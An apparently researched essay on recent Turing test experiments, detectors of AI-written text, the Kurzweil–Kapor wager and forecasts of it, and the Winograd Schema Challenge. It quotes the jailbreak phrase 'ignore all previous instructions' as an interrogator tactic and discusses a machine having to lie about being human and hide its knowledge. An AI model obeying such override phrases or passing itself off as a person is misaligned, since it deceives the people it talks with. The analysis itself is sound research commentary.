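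GPT-4o passed for human 21% of the time in these games, where it never had a persona, and 77% of the time in the two-party study, where it had one. The games differ, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the persona's effect, but the 21% is clearly a poor measure of what GPT-4o could do. A forecaster who treated it as a measure of capability would have concluded that nearly sixty years of work had produced no progress.

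Jones and Bergen deny that the importance of the prompt undermines the pass. They argue that ELIZA also runs on instructions a person wrote, that a model without instructions fails trivially because it identifies itself as an AI, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting it. These are good replies to the charge that the models did not really pass, but they don't settle what the pass shows. As Jones and Bergen concede, the models had the goal and plenty of context, yet did not work out how to seem human until somebody told them. Interrogators were responding partly to the researchers' own understanding of how people recognise each other online.

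Temtsin and colleagues compare the personas with Eugene Goostman's. The prompts in the two-party study told the model that it was young and sassy, didn't know much and was bad at maths, all of which excuse poor answers, much as Goostman's age and nationality did. Such excuses help less in the three-party game, because a real person is answering the same interrogator on the other half of the screen. Jones and Bergen argue from this that superficial tricks can make a model fail but can't by themselves make it succeed, since it has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. The argument works only if interrogators compare the witnesses on something that tricks can't supply, and Jones and Bergen's own records of the games give some reason to doubt that they do.

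### What the interrogators asked

In 61% of games the interrogator made small talk, about the witness's day or job. In half of them the interrogator asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% the interrogator simply asked whether the witness was human, and in 13% tested its awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface. Questions of the kind that Turing imagined, which test knowledge or reasoning, came up in only 12%. (A game could count under several headings.)

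Interrogators' reasons followed the same pattern. They mentioned linguistic style most often (27%), then conversational flow (23%), and many reported only a feeling. The 2025 preprint by Jones and Bergen prints a few complete verdicts. One interrogator chose GPT-4.5 over a person with 87% confidence because it "had human vibes" whereas the other witness had "human imitation vibes". Another chose ELIZA, also with 87% confidence, and wrote of the real human, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". Jones and Bergen found that many people chose ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI, so its wins were not all due to inattention.

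Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that aims to make a model drop its role. Few of them did either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators who would have been right anyway. Interrogators were least often right when they asked about the weather or human experience. According to the paper, the texts that models learn from are full of people describing what it is like to be in love.

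Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it did not know something or had made a mistake tended to be right, and lack of knowledge was one of the most accurate reasons they gave. Turing expected that a machine would need to hide its skill at arithmetic, but a current model needs to hide most of what it knows. A more knowledgeable model gives itself away more often unless it also conceals its knowledge, so a gain in general capability could lower its win rate.

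Turing wanted interrogators to be able to ask about almost any subject. The rules of these games allowed that, but the interrogators mostly made small talk. A pass is therefore good evidence that a model can manage small talk in the right style, but much weaker evidence of the abilities that Dennett thought a conversation could probe.

### Longer games and other judges

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with fifteen-minute games. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had since withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Again, both language models passed, though GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50% after a statistical correction.

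Temtsin and colleagues note that these scores are nearer to 50% than GPT-4.5's was, and ask whether still longer games would change the outcome. That comparison is hard to interpret because the models differ. Llama and ELIZA allow a fairer one, because both also played five-minute games against Prolific workers. Llama's score fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Chance could account for either drop, but both are what one would expect if extra time helped the interrogator. Even with the extra time, interrogators could not reliably identify Llama. GPT-5 is far stronger than Llama on most benchmarks, but its score here was almost the same.

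Temtsin and colleagues obtained the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than any of those that passed in San Diego. To follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, the researchers set no time limit and also ran the original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Players sat in separate rooms, practised with the chat program beforehand, and took part in only one game each. At the end, the interrogator placed sticky notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the two laptops.

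Interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games between a man and a woman, the comparison Turing's criterion calls for, so a machine would have to deceive them about 57% of the time to meet it. GPT-4-Turbo deceived them 3% of the time. The persona models in San Diego scored from 56% to 73%, so they would roughly meet Turing's criterion if the rate from those 37 games in New Zealand also applies to other players.

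| | Jones and Bergen, short games | Jones and Bergen, long games | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 | GPT-5, Llama 3.1 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Character in the prompt | Young introvert who uses slang | The same | Local student who writes formally, in up to two sentences, with some grammatical errors |
| Time | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
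| Interrogators | Students and Prolific workers, online | Prolific workers, online | People from one university, in person, none with a background in computer science or philosophy |
| Machine taken for the human | 73%, 56% | 59%, 56% | 3% |

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but their own data provide little support for this. They found that a game's length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, and the interrogator was right in all four games that ended within five minutes. That analysis is weak, because interrogators decided when to stop and were almost never wrong about the computer. The fifteen-minute games are better evidence against the suggestion, because they lasted about as long as the average game in New Zealand and Llama and GPT-5 still passed.

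The model and its prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo was told to write formally, whereas the successful persona used slang, and interrogators in San Diego cited linguistic style more than anything else. GPT-4o, a model from the same family, lost 83% of its games against the American students when it had no persona, so a heavy defeat for GPT-4-Turbo is roughly what one would expect. The New Zealand interrogators still did better than the American students, perhaps because they were in a quiet room, had only one game to play, and shared a campus with the human witness. Neither team tested GPT-4-Turbo with the slang persona in a three-party game, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

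Temtsin and colleagues go too far when they call reports of a pass "premature". The model they tested was older and had a different character, so its failure is compatible with a newer model passing. They think their result might extend to other language models, but they tested only one.

### When software does the judging

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, so an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The witnesses were therefore distinguishable, in the sense that interrogators reacted to a real difference between them but misinterpreted it. Jones and Bergen consider whether this amounts to failing a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also vary in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine might just be unusually good at seeming human, as it might be at writing poetry.

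Some programs can distinguish people from language models in these games more accurately than the human interrogators did. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which Jones co-wrote, tested programs on 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. For each pair, the program had to identify which conversation was with a person. The human interrogators had been correct on 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector based on how probable a text's wording is for a language model, was correct on 89%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 76%.

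The persona accounts for most of the difficulty language models had with the task. The table shows the share of correct answers for witnesses with and without a persona.

| Judge | Witness without persona | Witness with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

The persona designed to fool people also fooled two much newer language models much of the time, though their accuracy, unlike people's, stayed above chance. GPTZero did about as well with the persona as without it, but it scored only 59% on ELIZA, which both language models identified as a machine every time. Hager and colleagues infer that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. They also warn that the best judges were released after the witnesses and may have been trained on the witnesses' writing. Newer witnesses might therefore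 be harder to detect.

These programs only read. The human interrogators could choose their questions, and another experiment suggests that this usually helps people a great deal. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October, report 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The tests covered three language tasks (captions for pictures, word associations and conversation) and three visual ones (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look). An earlier and smaller version of the work, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, shows how the scoring works. In it, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) define a task's detectability as

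½ [p(H|H) + p(M|M)]

where p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges call human and p(M|M) the share of machine answers that they call machine. A perfect imitator gives 0.5 and one that everybody catches gives 1. In the conversation task, judges read finished dialogues. They called 66% of the human speakers human and recognised 47% of the machines, which gives 0.57. Picture captions also came to 0.57, and word associations to 0.53. The last figure is unsurprising, because a judge can't learn much about anyone from a single word.

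The same team then built a mobile version in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, over one to twenty exchanges. Judges identified the machine every time. ChatGPT 3.5 had imitated people better than most of the other systems when judges only read transcripts, so a weaker model doesn't explain the result. The live judges knew what they were looking for, chose the topics and could compare two answers to the same question. Claims that machines are close to indistinguishable from people in conversation are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether judges could question the machines.

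### Imitation scores and benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues report that their imitation results correlated only minimally with standard performance measures, which is consistent with GPT-4o's score in San Diego. If imitating people required general capability, models that do well on benchmarks should also be good imitators. In test theory, the weak correlation is called a lack of convergent validity.

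Another 2026 experiment seems at first to contradict it. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, removed people from the game altogether. For two models A and B, a copy of B questions an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or model A pretending to be B. A passes against B if

P(B answers correctly) ≤ ½ + ε

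where ε is a small allowance. The researchers played 2,160 such games among nine models and gave each a score that averages how often it fooled others and how often it judged correctly. The resulting order differs from that of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of standard benchmarks, only in two swaps between neighbours. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first in both and the small Ministral 8B last.

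The judges' questions probably explain much of the contrast. About 63% of these games included at least one question on mathematics, science, logic, coding or facts. A weak model pretending to be a strong one can't answer such questions the way the strong one would. When the researchers forbade the strongest models to use cues of style or identity, most outcomes stayed about the same, so style alone doesn't explain the ranking.

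There are reasons for caution. The nine models ranged from a small one to the best available, and almost any sensible measure would separate them. Half of the score is for judging, which the machine in an ordinary Turing test never has to do. A model can also be much better at one half than the other. GPT-5.4 was the best at fooling others, with 91%, but judged correctly only 55% of the time. Still, Mitropolsky and colleagues show that an imitation game can rank models by something close to general capability if the judges ask hard questions, which people chatting with strangers for five minutes mostly don't do.

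### Humanlikeness, substitution and intelligence

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a person and avoids matching their idea of a machine. In 1950, a machine would have been given away mainly by its lack of intelligence. Once machines could do arithmetic and play chess, interrogators came to look for personality and tone instead. On this view, an unchanged system could pass one year and fail the next because people had learned what to look for. A forecast about passing the test therefore depends partly on what the interrogators know about machines.

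Jones and Bergen also see the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. A pass is direct evidence of this. The interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to identify it, so people with no reason for suspicion should be even easier to deceive. Jones and Bergen worry about fraud, manipulation and what Dennett called "counterfeit people". They also think such systems could undetectably take over parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. This claim about jobs needs more support, because no interrogator in these games needed anything done. A customer who can't tell that a shop assistant is a program may still notice if it fails to issue a refund.

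Others give the pass more weight. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, answer yes. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains that they consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence, much as we do when we judge people, and reject any single decisive test. The lowest level, which they call the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels.

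*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reasonably uses the result as one piece of evidence among several. In Briefly's extract, the comment cites GPT-4.5 being judged human 73% of the time, readers preferring literary texts by language models to those by human experts, and language models' work on mathematics, exam problems and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. The Turing test result adds to the case because no program like ELIZA has been judged human close to 50% of the time in a three-party game with a working check on the judges. However much the persona helped, the model had to understand unexpected messages well enough to stay in character.

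The argument still depends mostly on the other evidence, since the olympiad medals and exam results would support its conclusion almost as well without the Turing test. An argument based on the test alone would apply equally to Llama 3.1, which did about as well as GPT-5 in the long games. A pass can help to show that a system is more than a bag of tricks, but a forecaster can't use it to determine which of two language models is closer to human-level reasoning.

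CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in Science arguing that the test still shapes talk of general intelligence long after researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark. The article also objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. The San Diego games give that objection some support, since one of the surest signs that a witness was human was that they didn't know the answer.

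## The Kurzweil–Kapor wager on a stricter Turing test

In April 2002, Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet on a version of the Turing test that specified most of the details Turing had left open. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass by the end of 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

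Only a test held under the wager's rules can settle it, so announcements like the one about Eugene Goostman don't count. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil expects a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

### The rules

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) puts a committee of three in charge of the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, are two of the members. Those two choose the third, and if they can't agree, the foundation picks someone who holds a middle position. The committee writes the detailed procedure, with the main goal of preventing cheating. It also appoints three judges and three human foils, who compete against the machine and must be strangers to the judges.

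Each judge interviews the machine and all three foils by text message for two hours each, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. All four candidates try to seem human and may invent a life story. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even an external one, so a judge presumably couldn't run the transcripts through a detector such as GPTZero.

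After the interviews each judge declares every candidate human or machine, then ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two foils.

Suppose the judges rank the candidates as follows, and each calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

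| | Machine | Foil A | Foil B | Foil C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Judges 1 and 2 mistake Foil C for the machine, so the machine wins the vote by two to one. But its median rank of 2 beats only Foil C's, and it needs to match two foils, so it fails. It would have passed if Judge 1 had swapped the machine, in second place, with Foil B, in third. The machine's median would still be 2, but Foil B's would fall to 2 as well, and a tie counts in the machine's favour.

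With only three judges, the result depends heavily on chance. If a machine were so good that the judges ranked all four candidates at random, it would have an even chance of finishing in the top two, and ties would raise its chance of passing to 9/16, or about 56%. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but do not specify how many the machine must pass. This machine would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three only 18% of the time. The committee will have to choose one of these thresholds, which could decide the bet.

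Kurzweil, a committee member or the foundation may call a session before 2029 and supply one computer for it. If Kurzweil or a committee member calls the session, that person must find the money for it. The foundation need not hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Kurzweil needs just one pass to win, so early sessions can only help him.

### What each man thinks a pass requires

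Kurzweil argued in *Bet 1* that written language can represent all human thought, and that a competent judge can touch on all human knowledge in a short time by jumping from current events to personal history to what something feels like. He concluded that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed test. He counted Deep Blue as having passed a "narrow" Turing test in chess, so he did not repeat Hofstadter's mistake about that game. But he made the same kind of assumption about conversation, that systems without the capability would almost never pass.

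Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. He thought conversation was different because people's bodies, senses and emotions shape what they can think and say. Kurzweil expected a machine to learn largely by reading. Kapor objected that most knowledge of physical and emotional experience is tacit, so a machine can't learn it from books. A smart judge determined to expose the machine would ask about such experience.

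Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling one. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and learn by dealing with people. He noted that the test measures performance, so a machine has to answer questions about feeling convincingly, whether or not it feels anything.

Jones and Bergen's games already provide some evidence against Kapor. Questions about human experience were among the least useful to their interrogators, so people have evidently written down more about being human than he supposed. But those interrogators had only a few minutes, and Kapor had a much more determined judge in mind.

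If a machine without a body or senses passes in 2029, Kapor's main claim is false. A pass would not show that Kurzweil was right to claim that only human-level intelligence can pass. Testing that claim would require checking whether the winning system also does well at other things that people of ordinary intelligence can do. A failure would show only that Kurzweil was wrong about the date. Whether it also supported Kapor would depend on the transcripts. It would support his view if the judges caught the machine because it described the smell of a wet dog wrongly, but not if they caught it because it answered too quickly.

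### What two hours would add

A longer interview gives the machine more chances to make a mistake. In the five-minute games, a typical conversation had eight messages, of which the machine wrote about four. It would write about 88 in two hours at the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games. If each reply has a 1% chance of revealing that it is a machine, it goes undetected in 96% of the short conversations and 41% of the long ones. The judge can also return to an earlier answer, set a problem that takes twenty minutes, or teach the candidate something and check whether it has learned.

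The wager's terms also address some other faults of earlier contests. Kapor's side has a say in choosing the judges and has good reason to want demanding ones. A machine could still claim to be a 13-year-old with poor English, as Goostman did, but the judges would compare it with three real people and have two hours to test its story. The rules don't require the judges to know about AI, however. This may matter more than the time limit, since few interrogators in the five-minute games thought to try a jailbreak.

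Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, has a separate question about a test that does require such knowledge. Forecasters predict when an AI will first pass this "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the human foils all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to expose the machine and the foils try to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the foils. That pass mark is lower than the wager's, but the judges and foils are tougher opponents.

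### A machine that must lie

These stricter terms make it harder to pass by a shortcut, but they also require things that have little to do with intelligence. A machine that writes a good essay in four seconds, or can discuss both Hungarian grammar and kidney disease, reveals that it is a machine. It has to hide its speed and most of its knowledge for two hours and remember what it has pretended not to know. It also has to deny being a machine and invent a past. Kurzweil accepted this and thought it strengthened his case. He concluded that a machine would need more than ordinary human intelligence to pass, because defending a fictional history is harder than defending a real one.

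If he is right, a machine could reach human-level intelligence and still fail. A machine well above that level could also fail if its developers have trained it to be honest about what it is. A human foil would also decline to explain how to make a chemical weapon, but declining with a polite paragraph about policy would probably expose the machine. An unwillingness to be rude probably would too, since interrogators in San Diego sometimes took rudeness as a sign of a person.

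Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, noticed this problem when they used an adversarial Turing test to define when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. They warned that judges might still be able to tell that an AGI was a machine long after its capabilities and economic value had become very high. In their version, the machine competes against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts on various topics. Wide knowledge therefore no longer marks a candidate as a machine, which removes part of the problem, although the machine still has to lie to pass.

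People usually reply that somebody could train such a system to pass. This is mostly convincing where the obstacle is honesty or refusals. A persona prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 imitate a person well for five minutes. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can also retrain it, even against the developer's wishes. It therefore seems too strong to claim, as a commenter did on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market about high-quality Turing tests, that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires.

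The reply is weaker on hiding knowledge. Playing one particular person for two hours, with that person's gaps and misconceptions, is a separate skill, and a system may be excellent at law or engineering without having it. The wager also depends on whether anyone enters a suitable system before 2030. Kurzweil's side would have to obtain a strong model, or a company that makes such models would have to build one that poses as a human and let it compete, which companies that sell honest assistants may not want to do.

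A failure is therefore weak evidence that human-level systems don't exist. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that they exist in 2029 at 0.8, and thinks that incapable systems would pass 2% of the time. If capable systems would pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the forecaster's probability to 0.29. If they would pass only 40% of the time, because few developers build systems to impersonate humans, a failure lowers it only to 0.71.

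### What forecasters expect

The two best-known forecasts of the wager differ widely. On Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. The price on Manifold, where people trade mainly with play money, has stayed much lower.

| Date | Site and question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manifold: Kurzweil wins the bet | 60% |
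| October 2025 | Metaculus: an AI completes the bet's test before 2030 | 85% |
| November 2025 | Manifold: an AI passes the Long Bets version by the end of 2029 | 52% |
| November 2025 | Manifold: a market with the same title as the Metaculus question | 55% |
| June 2026 | Manifold: an AI passes the Long Bets version by the end of 2029 | 54% |

The November prices appear beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The June price, from 985 traders, comes from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which tracks such markets.

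The settlement terms are an obvious explanation for the gap. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* pays out on "yes" only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, and no other Turing test counts. Traders therefore have to allow for the possibility that a machine able to pass never takes part, that the committee can't agree, or that either man concedes. If they agreed with Metaculus that a machine capable of passing was 85% likely, a price of 52% would mean they gave such a machine only a 61% chance of winning Kurzweil the bet.

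That is possible, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The market that copied the Metaculus title stood at 55%, only three points above the Long Bets market, while forecasters on Metaculus gave 85% to a question with the same title. Questions with identical titles can have different detailed terms, but most of the difference probably comes from the participants and their incentives. A trader who trusted the 85% could buy at 52% in the Long Bets market and expect to gain about 13% a year until the end of 2029, which may not be worth the wait when other markets pay out within weeks.

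Metaculus' forecasts also seem inconsistent with each other. In October 2025, the median date on its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, and forecasters gave a 75% chance of a pass by October 2033. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches about 54% at the end of 2029, which is almost the same as Manifold's price for the wager but 31 points away from Metaculus' own wager question. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the adversarial test requires expert judges and foils and nobody has promised to hold one, whereas the wager's final session is due in 2029. But the adversarial test question also has fewer forecasters (175) and a lower pass mark, and it accepts a well-designed test from anyone, so a difference that large is hard to justify from the terms alone.

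The *AGI When?* market is even harder to reconcile with the others. It gives an average year, which moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 in May 2026. Since the latest year on offer is about 2050, an average of 2046 allows at most a 19% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. A month later, Manifold traders put the chance at 54% for the Long Bets version, one of the two sets of criteria that *AGI When?* refers its traders to.

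## The Winograd Schema Challenge and common sense

Kapor and Kurzweil tried to repair the Turing test by lengthening the interview and tightening its rules. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed dropping the interview. They complained that a machine in Turing's game has to invent a false identity to answer a question like "How tall are you?", and thought it should be able to show that it thinks without pretending to be somebody. They also objected that conversation let programs in the Loebner contests evade questions with puns, jokes and outbursts, and that two people reading the same transcript could disagree about the verdict. They wanted a replacement that any adult native speaker of English would find easy and that could be marked without expert judges.

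### One word that changes the answer

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair about councillors and demonstrators in 1972. Readers seem to understand both versions correctly because they know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small.

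The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. This defeats any trick that ignores the "special word", the one that differs between the two sentences. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun answers "the suitcase" for both versions. It is right about only one of them, so its expected score is 50%, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%.

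A program might still exploit the special word without understanding the sentence. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", only the women can be pregnant, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the word "fast" already suggests the racecar. Levesque and colleagues ruled out both kinds of item and called the remaining ones "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large collection of English text would not help much.

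The paper "The Winograd Schema Challenge" considers the claim that anything that passes is almost certainly thinking as people do, but settles for a weaker one, that it is behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. The paper also says that a program would need common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life to pass. This in effect assumes that systems without common sense would almost never pass.

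Hofstadter had warned Davis against that assumption in a February 2011 email, which Kocijan, Davis and colleagues later printed in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). He expected the challenge to produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. He had once thought that only general intelligence could win at chess, and he now expected brute force to pass a language test as it had won at chess. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

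### From 58% to 90%

Schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and many promising sentences had no natural counterpart. The organisers of the only competition, held at a conference in 2016, therefore began with pronoun problems taken mostly from books and magazines and saved the schemas for a second round. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* reports that 21 people gave the intended answer 91% of the time. The organisers kept 60 problems and 60 schema sentences on which people reliably agreed.

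Six programs entered the competition, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The best scored 58%, or 35 out of 60. If every problem had two options, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge that the published examples required, so the programs did poorly on new ones. NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* page records that the organisers awarded no prize and held no second round, so the competition never reached its Winograd schemas.

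In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le tried another approach, using a language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is. They replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and chose the sentence to which the model gave a higher probability. Later teams also fine-tuned their models, training them further on examples of the task. The scores in the table are for the 273 published schema sentences and come from Kocijan and colleagues and from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019).

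| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on similar problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 1,886 similar problems | 83.1% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues got 72.5% from BERT, much as Hovy had predicted. By November, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, had scored 90.1%, just above the 90% that some forecasting questions use as a pass mark. Because the test had 273 sentences, that score is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 93%. Two studies measured human accuracy at 92.1% and 96.5%, so RoBERTa was near the lower figure.

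### Building WinoGrande

WinoGrande is a collection of about 44,000 similar problems. Sakaguchi and colleagues built it because they suspected that models were exploiting patterns in the small set that experts had written. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 40 cents for each pair of sentences. To keep the topics varied, workers had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. The two sentences also had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers then checked each question. It passed if most of them chose the intended answer and they agreed that the answer was clear and that the words around the blank did not give it away. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed.

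People can miss patterns that a machine would pick up, so the researchers then applied a filter called AfLite:

1. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the answers to the rest from those numbers alone.
3. They ranked the questions by how often the classifiers were right, and removed up to 500 that the classifiers answered correctly at least 75% of the time.
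4. They repeated the last two steps until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal.

This left 12,282 questions, and most of the rejected ones went into a larger training set. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test questions after training on about 41,000 examples, while people scored 94%. It scored no better than chance after training on only the 9,248 filtered examples, but reached 75% with about 10,000 examples from the larger set. RoBERTa therefore learned mostly from questions that AfLite had rejected as too easy. It may have learned shortcuts from them, or it may have needed easier examples to learn the task. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the researchers had filtered the test questions to remove shortcuts.

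Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that their score of 90.1% on the original schemas might show only how common giveaway patterns were in that set. WinoGrande also has faults. Its filter, AfLite, often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered questions had no twin. Without the twin, a trick that ignores the special word could score above 50%. Some questions are also badly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the test-taker has to say which were square. By 2021 a system called UNICORN had scored 91% on WinoGrande.

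### Scoring the sentences in pairs

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave three explanations for the apparent progress: lenient scoring, artefacts (accidental patterns in the items that give away the answer), and knowledge the models had gained from large training sets for the task.

A stricter scoring method gives credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25%. On the original schemas, RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 89.7% under the usual scoring and 79.4% under the stricter method. These scores correspond to 28 wrong answers across 136 pairs, each in a different pair. In each of those 28 pairs, RoBERTa chose the same noun twice, as a program that ignored the special word would. In the other 108 pairs, it correctly changed its answer.

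Only part of the ten-point fall counts against RoBERTa, because paired scoring also lowers the scores of people who make mistakes. If people's mistakes also fell in different pairs, the human scores of 92.1% and 96.5% would become about 84% and 93%. RoBERTa's shortfall would then roughly double, from about 2 and 7 points to about 5 and 14.

Elazar and colleagues looked for artefacts by deleting parts of the sentences. When they gave RoBERTa only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", it got 34% of pairs right. But earlier researchers had found 37 sentences that simple word associations could solve, and without those its score fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Removing the same sentences hardly changed RoBERTa's paired score on intact sentences, leaving it at 79.1%. Giveaway words near the pronoun therefore explain very little of its success.

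In another version, Elazar and colleagues deleted the two nouns and kept everything else. RoBERTa got 40% of pairs right, or 34% without the 37 sentences. The researchers expected people to be unable to answer such questions, so they took any score above chance as a sign of artefacts. However, the model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, and a person given the same choice could probably work out the answer from "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Some of that 40% may therefore come from the knowledge the test was meant to require.

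The objection about training is stronger. One of the original schemas depends on knowing that steel is hard, and WinoGrande's training set includes a sentence that compares steel with wood. Nobody can teach a model all of common sense one fact at a time. Elazar and colleagues therefore tested models without first training them on such problems. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word and had the model choose between the two possible words. The best model got 58% of pairs right on the original schemas but only 21% on WinoGrande.

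The best model still got 55% of pairs right on the original schemas after the researchers removed the 37 suspect sentences, so their conclusion that the models performed at chance goes too far. They reached it because they trusted WinoGrande more, though they conceded that its sentences are less natural. The model may have memorized some answers, since hundreds of articles quote the trophy sentence, but nobody showed that memorization explained the whole result.

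### Two of the authors withdraw the inference

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who had proposed the test, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan and others. They concluded that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common-sense reasoning. They admitted to having assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, machines would have to as well.

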